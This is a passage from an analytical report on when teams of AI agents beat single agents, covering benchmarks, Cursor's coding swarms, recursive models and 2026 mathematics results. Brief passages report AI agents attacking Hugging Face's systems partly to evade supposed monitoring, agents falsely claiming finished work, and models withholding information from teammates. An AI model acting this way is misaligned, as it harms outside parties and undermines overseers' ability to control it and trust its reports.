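In financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9 per cent with a single agent to 63.1 per cent with a team, an increase of 80.8 per cent. In Minecraft, it fell from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent, a drop of 70 per cent. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent at web research and office tasks, by 9.2 and 5.6 per cent. Across all six tasks and four designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

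The financial tasks divide easily into separate parts. One agent can read the regulatory news while a second studies company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and a coordinator can combine what they find. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and didn't examine any of them in depth. In Minecraft, by contrast, a good single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team gave one agent the job of finding the recipe and another the job of checking an inventory that every agent could already see. The messages between agents used up tokens that they needed for the task.

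The financial result is the best evidence in these studies that teamwork can help when the budget is the same. On tasks much like the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues describe, a single agent with the same tools succeeded little more than half as often as the team. The team was much more reliable but showed no qualitatively new capability, since the single agent already succeeded on a third of the tasks. A single agent might close some of the gap by planning the same division of work and doing each part in turn, especially if it could use more than a few thousand tokens.

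Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to help less, and eventually to hurt, as the single agent's success rate rose. They put the turning point at about 45 per cent. On the software and command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, although each result was based on only 20 tasks.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because an agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves less room for improvement. Strong agents also have more right answers to lose in a debate. But six sets of tasks are too few to separate the effect of the single agent's success rate from the effect of the kind of work. The single agent scored low on financial analysis, and the work also divided easily, so either could explain why teams did so well there. The single agent scored about the same on command-line tasks, but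 adding a coordinator made the results considerably worse. In the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule" and say it is not universal.

Their statistical model combines the AI model's ability, the number of tools, the size of the team and several measures of coordination. It explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) on combinations that the researchers held back from the fitting. A much simpler version that used only the first three explained about 36 per cent (R² = 0.360), so the measures of coordination added very little. The full model was better at choosing among designs, and picked the best one for 87 per cent of the held-back combinations. Those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks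 as the data used for fitting, so that figure may not carry over to new kinds of work.

Another result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator held this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. Averaged over all the tasks, independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time and single agents 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Teams with a coordinator failed almost exactly as often as single agents. The independent teams had no vote or checker, so their poor results don't count against the voting systems described earlier, but they do suggest that someone has to compare the agents' work before combining it.

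### When each agent knows something different

All the agents in a debate usually read the same question, so none of them has a fact that the others lack. Messages could matter more when the evidence is divided among the agents. Psychologists have studied this situation in people since the 1980s with a test called a hidden profile. Every member of a group receives some shared facts that favour a bad option, along with private facts that favour the best option when the group combines them. Human groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows and make too little use of the private facts.

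Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave such a test to copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. Each saw four shared criteria that favoured the wrong candidate and two of the six private criteria that favoured the right one.

| System | Right choices | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Five agents with split evidence, debating | 18.2% | 23,604 |
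| Vote among 5 answers from split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 answers from split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Every system with split evidence did worse than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, because the shared facts pointed each agent towards the same wrong candidate. More votes made a wrong answer more likely, as Condorcet's calculation predicts when most voters are wrong.

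Debate beat voting by 17 points on nearly the same budget, so communication had some effect, though probably not the intended one. In a placebo version, the agents received messages from unrelated problems and chose correctly 24.8 per cent of the time. When the other four agents all named the wrong candidate, an agent abandoned it in only 4 per cent of cases in the real debate, but in 63 per cent with the placebo messages. The unrelated messages apparently broke up a false consensus and left the agents close to guessing. In the real debate, all five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6 per cent of problems.

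The model solved the problem easily when one agent had all the evidence, and at about a thirtieth of the debate's cost. It is therefore better to put the evidence in one place when that is possible. A larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, failed in the same way in a smaller test. It solved all 50 problems with the full evidence and none when the evidence was split. It had put 94 per cent of its text into private thinking that the other agents couldn't read.

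*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), from Harvard and NTT Research, studies larger groups in which evidence is split among the agents. Each agent sees one small piece of a country's flag. The agents then meet in pairs, and one tells the other which country it believes the flag belongs to, sometimes with a reason. The listener can remember the last eight messages.

With GPT-4o agents, accuracy was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger ones. Small groups often agreed on the wrong country. Large groups seldom did, but they often split between the right country and a plausible rival. In one run with the French flag, a piece that showed blue ruled out Peru, but a piece with only red and white could have come from either country's flag. Four agents had too little decisive evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

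Probability helps to explain the peak. Suppose 20 per cent of the pieces clearly identify the right country and 3 per cent seem to identify the wrong one. The probability that no agent in a group of N has a clear piece is 0.8ᴺ, which is 41 per cent for four agents and 3 per cent for 16. The probability that no agent has a misleading piece is 0.97ᴺ, which is 61 per cent for 16 agents and 14 per cent for 64. A medium-sized group is therefore likely to include an agent with good evidence and no agent that stubbornly defends the wrong country, whereas a large group usually includes both kinds of agent.

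Pavlova and Tanaka say this explanation is incomplete. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, where agents with unclear pieces copy either camp equally readily, average accuracy keeps rising with group size. Accuracy peaks only when they both account for how misleading the pieces were in each run and let the agents with unclear pieces lean one way. The best group size depends on the flags, the pieces and the rules for conversation, so it need not be 16 for other tasks.

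In a version of the same game where all the agents could see one another's reports, better instructions on how to weigh those reports raised accuracy from 54 to 81 per cent, even though the model and the opportunities to communicate stayed the same. Teams that mixed GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 beat teams of either model alone, apparently because the two models made different mistakes when they looked at a piece.

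False beliefs can also spread through a team of agents, and testing a single agent would not show how far. Pavlova and Tanaka describe an incident in July 2026 in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few agents had wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. They posted this on a shared message board, and trying to avoid the supposed monitoring helped motivate the attack. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did.

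### Too many agents in one conversation

Accuracy can peak at an even smaller team size when all the agents have the same information. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) put one to eight copies of a model into a conversation. Each agent read everything said so far and added to it, and after three rounds the first agent wrote the answer. For two models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy often peaked at around four agents and then fell. For models a tenth of that size, accuracy only fell as the team grew.

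A longer conversation could by itself confuse a model, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler text that kept the total length the same for every team. In abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8 per cent with two agents, 72.5 per cent with four and 64.7 per cent with eight. Length therefore doesn't explain the drop from four agents to eight, which Li and colleagues attribute to repetition and conflicting lines of reasoning.

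The samples are small. Each team answered 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the fall from 72.5 to 64.7 per cent is a difference of four answers out of 51. The pattern is probably real, because it appeared in several subjects and in a second system, AutoGen, where agents debated more freely. The exact peak is much less certain, and there were exceptions. On philosophy questions, one model got worse with a few agents and then partly recovered with eight.

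The peak is also less impressive when compared with a single agent told to reason step by step. Li and colleagues found that such an agent, using the same models, matched or beat the best team on abstract algebra and on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

Unlike extra votes, extra speakers also add to everyone else's reading, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the total. Kim and colleagues found that a single agent took about 7 turns per task, decentralised teams 26 and hybrid teams 44. They fitted the number of turns, T, for a team of n agents with

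T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. In these teams it was the cost of coordination that grew more than in proportion to the number of agents. The formula rests on averages over a few small teams, so it is a poor guide to hundreds of agents, especially in a hierarchy.

### Agents with little practice in teamwork

Nearly all these teams consist of models that were trained to work alone and then told to cooperate. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that do well alone often do much worse with a partner, and calls for training models to collaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes two coding models that did worse together than one did alone.

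More capable models don't always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other and were all told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of models that had failed because they lacked skill, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had failed to cooperate.

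Failures that a few rules or rewards can reduce aren't fundamental limits on teams. Developers have also begun to train agents to work together, and none of the comparisons in this section tests such a team. The evidence from current models therefore suggests only that putting several agents on one problem is usually a poor use of a budget when they haven't been trained to work together.

Most of the models are also old or small. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have far surpassed, while PACE's own experiments and the upside-down U finding rely on much weaker open models. Better models could change the results in either direction. They would leave a team less room to improve on the same tasks, but they might also follow a plan more reliably and notice when another agent had a fact they lacked.

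Some results are more favourable to teams. *MoCo* (2026) compared 26 ways of combining different language models and found that collaboration beat no collaboration in 61 per cent of settings, including on problems where single models struggled. Some of these methods merge the models' parameters instead of having the models exchange messages. Crediting the gains to collaboration would require a comparison with a single model given the same budget.

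Comparing a team with a single agent on equal token budgets also leaves out time. Four agents that each use a quarter of the tokens may finish much sooner than one agent that uses them all, and for an urgent job the time saved could be worth a small loss of accuracy.

The choice of tasks limits these comparisons more than any of this. A single agent could attempt almost every task in them, and most of the work fitted easily into one model's context. Such tasks can't show whether a team has a qualitatively new capability. Showing that would require a job too large for one agent to complete even with the whole team's budget.

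## Jobs too large for one model's context: Cursor's coding agents

A complete web browser has far more code than a language model can take into account at once, and all its parts have to work together. In late 2025, Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI programming tool company Cursor, began testing whether AI agents could write one from scratch.

### The browser

Lin started with a single agent. He recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* that he asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then kept telling it to carry on. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the whole project, got stuck on details and announced success long before it had finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more exactly. With them, the system could build a simple browser that didn't run JavaScript, the language of programs inside web pages. Lin thought one agent would take far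 too long to build a full browser, so he tried to get ten times the progress by using ten times the computing power.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Lin's first team as agents of equal status, with no leader. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got through the work of two or three. A version without the lock was more robust, but the agents still picked small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

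Lin then separated the roles. A planner set out the work, a lead agent divided it among workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved most of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker. When Lin merged the planner into the lead agent, that agent had about ten duties at once. It went to sleep at random, stopped handing out tasks and claimed the job was finished.

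In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole browser and writes no code. If part of the job is big enough, the planner starts a second planner that takes over that part and can divide it again. Each worker takes one task, does it on its own copy of the code and sends back a report, including any concerns or unexpected findings. Workers don't communicate with one another.

This system ran for about a week without human help and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin said in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. During the interview, the browser displayed pages from Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly. The agents had disabled JavaScript until they finished that part of the browser.

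emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) complained that Cursor's announcement came with no working version, no build instructions and no demonstration that others could reproduce. The demonstration to Willison a week later partly answers this complaint. The phrase "from scratch" also overstated what the agents did, since they used an existing library for parts of the page layout and an existing JavaScript engine. Lin blamed his instructions, which hadn't ruled this out, and a later run had a list of libraries that agents must not use.

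Another programmer found the publicity so irritating that he built a rival browser with one agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and used no Rust libraries. It displayed Willison's site correctly except for a missing image. Nobody has compared the two browsers on the same pages, and a skilled person steered the single agent throughout, but the project shows that a basic browser doesn't need thousands of agents or a million lines of code.

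### SQLite from its manual

Cursor's second experiment, published in July 2026, had a much better measure of success. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. They worked from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests, a working copy or the internet. Cursor scored the result on a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and never told the agents that the suite existed.

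Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the browser-era system with a redesigned one that had the same models and the same amount of time. A commit is a saved change to the shared code, and a merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score after four hours, four mixes of models | 11–77% | 73–85% |
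| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst single file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 planning | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 planning | 19,013 | 4,645 |

Every mix of models eventually scored 100 per cent under the new system. The old system also scored 100 per cent with Claude Fable 5 as planner and 97 per cent with Opus 4.8, so for those models the redesign mostly made the work faster and tidier. It made more difference with Grok 4.5. The old run produced 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new run's pace, but in most of them agents were undoing or duplicating one another's work, and Cursor had to pause the run. The new run scored 80 per cent after four hours. A test of Grok 4.5 by itself would have given the same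 result before and after the redesign.

The choice of workers mattered most for cost. With GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the job cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, as worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* attributes the difference almost entirely to Composer's lower price. But by the outlet's own figures, the GPT-5.5 run also used more than five times as many tokens, 14.7 billion compared with 2.6 billion. Spending less on planning doesn't necessarily make the whole job cheaper. Planning with Fable 5 cost slightly less than with Opus, but Fable's workers used several times as many tokens, and the job cost $2,234.

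The results have two weaknesses as evidence about teams. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training, even though it was withheld during the run. The experiment also compared swarms only with other swarms, and no single agent tried the job with the same budget and grading. When Cursor describes GPT-5.5 as working "alone", it means that GPT-5.5 filled both roles in the swarm.

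### From a goal to working code

A planner first divides the manual into areas. Suppose one area is how the database stores tables on disk. A second planner takes that area and breaks it into tasks, such as writing the code that finds a free page in the file. The worker with that task needs to know what a page is and what the function it writes should return. It doesn't need the other 800-odd pages of the manual, so it can spend its whole context on one small problem. The planner never fills its context with code.

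Lin suspects that the swarm succeeds more because it saves context in this way than because many agents work at once. A single agent has to keep track of the overall goal while it handles details, and tends to do one of the two badly.

Some decisions affect several areas. Two planners working independently may each invent a way to represent a date. The old system ended up with three packages for the database language SQL. The new instructions require planners to make design decisions themselves and not give the same question to two groups. Agents record decisions in shared design documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a reference to it. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them and uses the references to find the affected code.

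The compiler, which turns source code into a program, catches another kind of mistake. If an agent changes the shared representation of a page, all the code that expected the old one fails to compile. Each agent that runs into the error finds a comment explaining the change and repairs its own part. Agents that had learned from human projects to leave core code alone needed explicit permission to change it.

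A program can compile and still give wrong answers, so the system also needs reviewers. Some see a worker's full record, others see only its output or the finished code, and some run on different models. This variety is meant to keep them from all missing the same mistake. The browser agents could also compare screenshots of their pages with reference images. Cursor used the SQLite test suite to measure how well the agents had done, not to help them during the work.

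The browser system allowed small errors, whereas the voting system in the million-move puzzle required every step to be right. When Lin required every commit to be error-free, one small mistake could stop the whole project, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. He got better results by letting small errors through and relying on other agents to fix them soon after. The error rate stayed low and steady. This works for software because a later change can fix an earlier one.

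Engineers designed most of the organisation. They chose the planner and worker roles, the rules for shared documents, the kinds of review and a neutral agent that settles merge conflicts. They also wrote a new system for tracking changes, because the usual one, Git, couldn't handle 1,000 commits a second. The agents decided how to divide the job, designed and wrote the database, and kept a short guide of surprises for agents that started later. The one time Lin let agents organise themselves, twenty of them got only as much done as two or three would have.

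### What a longer context buys

Models don't use every part of a long input equally well, even when the whole manual and all the code fit in their context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a study of eighteen commercial models in which performance fell as the input grew, by different amounts on different tasks. The paper's own two experiments with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, show how much the task matters.

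In the first, they put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose in front of short arithmetic problems. The model got about 6 per cent of the sums wrong with the longest padding, nearly the same as with none. An instruction at the top of the prompt also told the model to give its answer on a separate line in a fixed form. It always included this line when there was no padding, but left it out 25.5 per cent of the time with the longest padding. In 47 of those 51 cases, its arithmetic was still right.

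In the second, the model needed what it had already read. It kept the running balance of an account over as many as 100 transactions, some of which referred back to earlier ones. Its error rate per transaction rose from 2 per cent with under 2,000 tokens of context to 68 per cent with more than 36,000. These figures exclude percentage fees, which go wrong whenever the balance is already wrong.

So a bigger context doesn't guarantee that a model can do a bigger job. It helps most when the model has to find one thing in a long text, and much less when the answer depends on nearly all of the text.

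### Models that call themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the long text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's context. They give the model only the text's length, its opening and a way to access the rest. The model then writes code to read extracts, search for words, split the text into pieces and call a language model on each piece. The code stores the answers in further variables, and only a short part of anything it prints returns to the model's context. The model repeats this process until it returns a final answer.

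Suppose the text has 1,000 short questions, each with an author, and the task is to list every pair of authors who both asked about a place. There are 499,500 possible pairs, too many to write out in a single answer. The recursive model can call a language model 1,000 times to decide which questions are about places, then use ordinary code to pair their authors, and neither step needs a long context.

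The table shows scores and average costs per task for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls on pieces. Scores are percentages, and those in the last column include credit for partly correct lists.

| Method | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6–11 million) | Labelling and counting (131,000) | Finding pairs (32,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
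| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 (too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Code, but no calls on pieces | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Calls on pieces | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Pieces may be split again, to three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 scored almost nothing on the pairs task when it read the text directly, even though its 272,000-token context could have held the task eight times over. A different way of working improved the score, which a larger context wouldn't have done.

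The second row shows how much one model can do without helpers. On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from leaving the text in a file and searching it with code. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94 per cent on the research questions and 64 per cent on the code questions when given the text in a file. Both scores were slightly higher than those of the recursive model with one level of calls. Calls on pieces of the text clearly helped when a model had to understand nearly every line, as in labelling and counting.

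*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication with only 20 problems per test, found that the method can also make results worse. It tried two open models on labelling and counting with texts of up to 65,000 tokens. With the method, DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 per cent, while Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 to 60.0 per cent. Even DeepSeek's gain is doubtful, because Wang notes that without the method it had found the answers but scored zero for writing essays instead of using the required format. On a simple search, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to read the text directly and was 100 per cent accurate. One level of calls took 89 seconds and was 85 per cent accurate, and two levels took 345 seconds and were 70 per cent accurate.

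Training can improve the method. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a recursive model on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. In the largest case, the training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and the test texts had up to 4 million, with more to find. The model's scores on the long tasks rose nearly in step with its scores on the short ones. A model that read the text directly learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. The recursive model probably improved more on long tasks because a program that loops over ten pieces is almost the same as one that loops over a thousand, and each call still gets a short piece of a familiar kind.

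Practice also helped with new subjects when the work could be divided in the same way. Training the recursive model to find texts with a similar writing style, for example, made it better at finding similar mathematics problems. The gain was much smaller on eight harder sets of problems that didn't directly share the practice tasks' structure, where practice on the short tasks raised the best trained model's average score only from 46.1 to 48.5 per cent. The average reached 58.5 per cent after training on examples prepared by Claude Opus 5.5, which had first worked out a good way to divide each kind of problem, so the division again came from something more capable than the workers.

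### When splitting a job pays

Cursor's planners and the recursive models both benefit from short contexts, but they lose information whenever one agent passes work to another. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* says that agents can check their own logs when something looks wrong, but after enough summaries only a conclusion remains, and the next agent takes it as given.

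Anchan and Sen turn this trade-off into a formula. Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents assumed that an agent uses its context perfectly. Anchan and Sen instead let the chance of a mistake, ε, grow with the length of the context, c. They define the loss of a step as

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)),

so that the losses of successive steps add up, and the chance of finishing without a mistake is e raised to minus the total. A job has L steps. It starts with c₀ tokens, and each step adds k more. One agent working alone therefore has a total loss of

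g(c₀ + k) + g(c₀ + 2k) + … + g(c₀ + Lk).

Now suppose a fresh agent takes over after every step, with a summary of s tokens from the last one. Its context is always short, but each handoff adds a loss h for whatever the summary left out. The total is

g(c₀ + k) + (L − 1) × [g(c₀ + s + k) + h].

Splitting the job after every step eventually does better than using a single agent if, late in the job, the single agent's extra loss per step is greater than h, the loss from one handoff. The condition is easier to meet if each agent does several steps before handing over, because the extra loss avoided over all those steps then only has to exceed h. If accuracy doesn't fall with length, splitting avoids no loss, and one agent always does at least as well.

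When loss rises in a straight line, by λ per token, splitting after every step wins once

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an account in which c₀ is 1,000 tokens, k is 400, s is 300, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so splitting starts to win at 22 transactions. If the loss with an empty context is 0.002, the formulas give these chances of getting every transaction right:

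| Transactions | One agent | New agent after each transaction | New agent after every five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful because the single agent makes few extra mistakes in its first few steps. For a long job, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), or 4.5 here.

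Those numbers are invented, but Anchan and Sen also tested the idea on the account task with gpt-oss-20b. They measured how much accuracy fell with length and with each handoff, and predicted that splitting the work would give better results from about 10 transactions. When a new agent took over after every five transactions, the final balance was right in 64 per cent of accounts with 20 transactions, compared with 49 per cent for a single agent. With 100 transactions, the figures were 10 per cent and zero. Both systems wrote about 10,000 tokens in the long accounts, but the single agent had to read ten times as many. They didn't test accounts with fewer than 20 transactions, so the predicted turning point is unconfirmed.

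The handoffs in this test were unusually easy to write because transactions could refer back at most twelve steps, and each agent had instructions to pass on the last twelve transactions and all open holds. In research or software design, an agent often can't tell which details will matter later.

Anchan and Sen also report a case where the way the task was split mattered greatly. GPT-5 had to work out several investors' transactions from long price tables. It scored 57.0 with repeated answers and a vote, and 96.5 when experts assigned separate agents to each investor, which cost only 16 per cent more. Automatic methods of organising the agents gained at most 6.6 points and cost at least twice as much. The experts' split barely helped the older GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, since a short context is little use to a model that can't do the individual steps.

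### Fifty agents in Minecraft

In autumn 2026, researchers from the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation in the video game Minecraft. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, the agents apparently ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, a far newer model than those that wrote Cursor's browser. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the group dropped many of its more ambitious plans. After that the agents survived, but they became cautious and bureaucratic. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

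An earlier Minecraft study, *Project Sid* (2024), counted it as progress that agents developed specialised roles and followed collective rules. The fertilizer operator had a specialised role too, but a group of four was doing a job that hardly needed one person. Cursor's planners and workers were useful because each role reduced what another agent had to keep in its context.

The goal of "thriving" was also vague, and the agents had no equivalent of a compiler or test suite for checking their plans. The researchers said the behaviour resembled what they had seen with coding agents, and it was also similar to that of Lin's first team of equals, which avoided hard tasks. But this was one reported run with no smaller group or single agent for comparison, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to the group's size. It also doesn't prove that groups need a leader. When the researchers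 set teams against each other in a strategy game, GPT agents that behaved like a hive beat Claude agents with a single leader by six games to one, although the difference in models may have affected the result.

### A new ability or a way round a limit

The best argument that splitting a job creates a new ability comes from tasks that already fit in one model's context. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on the pairs task, which fit easily in its context, and 58 when it could write a program and call a smaller model on the pieces. Training on short tasks then carried over to texts dozens of times longer, which suggests that the method can keep scaling to lengths at which a single reading fails. Larger contexts may never make splitting unnecessary, because people will also want larger jobs done. On this view, the whole system can do work of any length even though no single call can.

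The case against a new ability compares a group of agents with a single model that can be run repeatedly. A recursive language model is one model that uses itself as a tool. Anchan and Sen point out that an agent that clears its context and continues from its own notes is the same system as a chain of agents, so a second agent isn't essential. Kimi K2 did better when it read the text without splitting it, and if later models lose less accuracy as texts get longer, splitting will help only with longer and longer texts.

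The second argument is stronger under this report's definition of a qualitatively new capability. These systems do what one model call can't, but the evidence doesn't show that a single agent with a file system, good notes and the same budget couldn't do the same work. Cursor came closest to testing this when its first single agent went off course on the browser project. But that agent used an older model with little more than a plan and repeated encouragement, and Lin moved from one agent to many for speed.

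Many agents working at once are much faster than one. One group of Cursor's agents, working on a single part of the browser, had apparently written 514 million tokens after 46 hours, according to a screen shown in Willison's interview. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second nonstop would need about 60 days to write that many.

It is less clear how fast useful work grows with the number of agents. Lin reports that the browser system's token output rose in proportion to its size. But tokens and commits are poor measures of progress, as the old Grok run showed, and Cursor hasn't published a comparison of the same job done by 10, 100 and 1,000 agents.

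## Mathematics in 2026: ten thousand agents and single stronger models

Unlike Cursor's SQLite test, open problems in mathematics have no published answers for a model to have memorized. Between September and November 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of these problems, including two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. About 10,000 agents worked on one of the two, and a mathematician solved the other with Anthropic's model Claude. Most of the remaining results apparently took a single agent and a single prompt.

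| | Navier–Stokes (September) | OpenAI's release (October) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who did the work | About 10,000 agents that exchanged messages | Mostly one agent and one prompt per problem | One mathematician and Claude |
| Time or computing power | 88 hours, about 130 billion tokens | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute for the average result | About six weeks, computing power unknown |
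| Checked in Lean | Yes | 42 per cent within four days | Yes |

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed and has a density of 1, the main equation is

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any force from outside. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

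A fluid's speed can grow without limit while its total energy stays finite, according to the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force pushes it into a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate the force behind it, but that force will normally blow up too. In OpenAI's solution, the terms that add up to the force grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

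The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two ask for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and two ask for a proof that it can break down. OpenAI assigned these two pairs to separate groups of agents.

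Nearly 100 agents also spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They proved that these flows can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes looked the most promising, moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights, which they turned into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents had started, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

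People therefore made several important decisions, including where to send the agents and when the groups should share what they had learned, though the agents appear to have done the mathematics.

OpenAI reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. That is one message for about every 48,000 tokens, so they did most of their work between messages. If 10,000 agents shared the work equally, each wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages. No agent could have followed the whole discussion, because even at 50 tokens a message it would have come to 135 million tokens, far more than fits in a model's context.

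A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce as much text. The swarm was much faster, but OpenAI's account doesn't include a run with fewer agents, so we can't tell whether a smaller group could have done the same work. Noam Brown, who works on cooperation between agents at OpenAI, has said he has no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because such runs are expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars".

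Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on similar problems at the same time. They had proved that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI recognises that they did so first. OpenAI says its staff and agents didn't see this work before it was released, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Understanding AI reports that in November the two announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. This makes me doubt that only a huge swarm could have made progress in this area, though it doesn't show that they would have solved the problem alone, since they had OpenAI's proof to learn from by then.

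### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model and links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so the model was probably the one in that announcement or a later version. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most thorough public service.

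*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. For one problem, the model proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Most of the results were general proofs. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching through cases.

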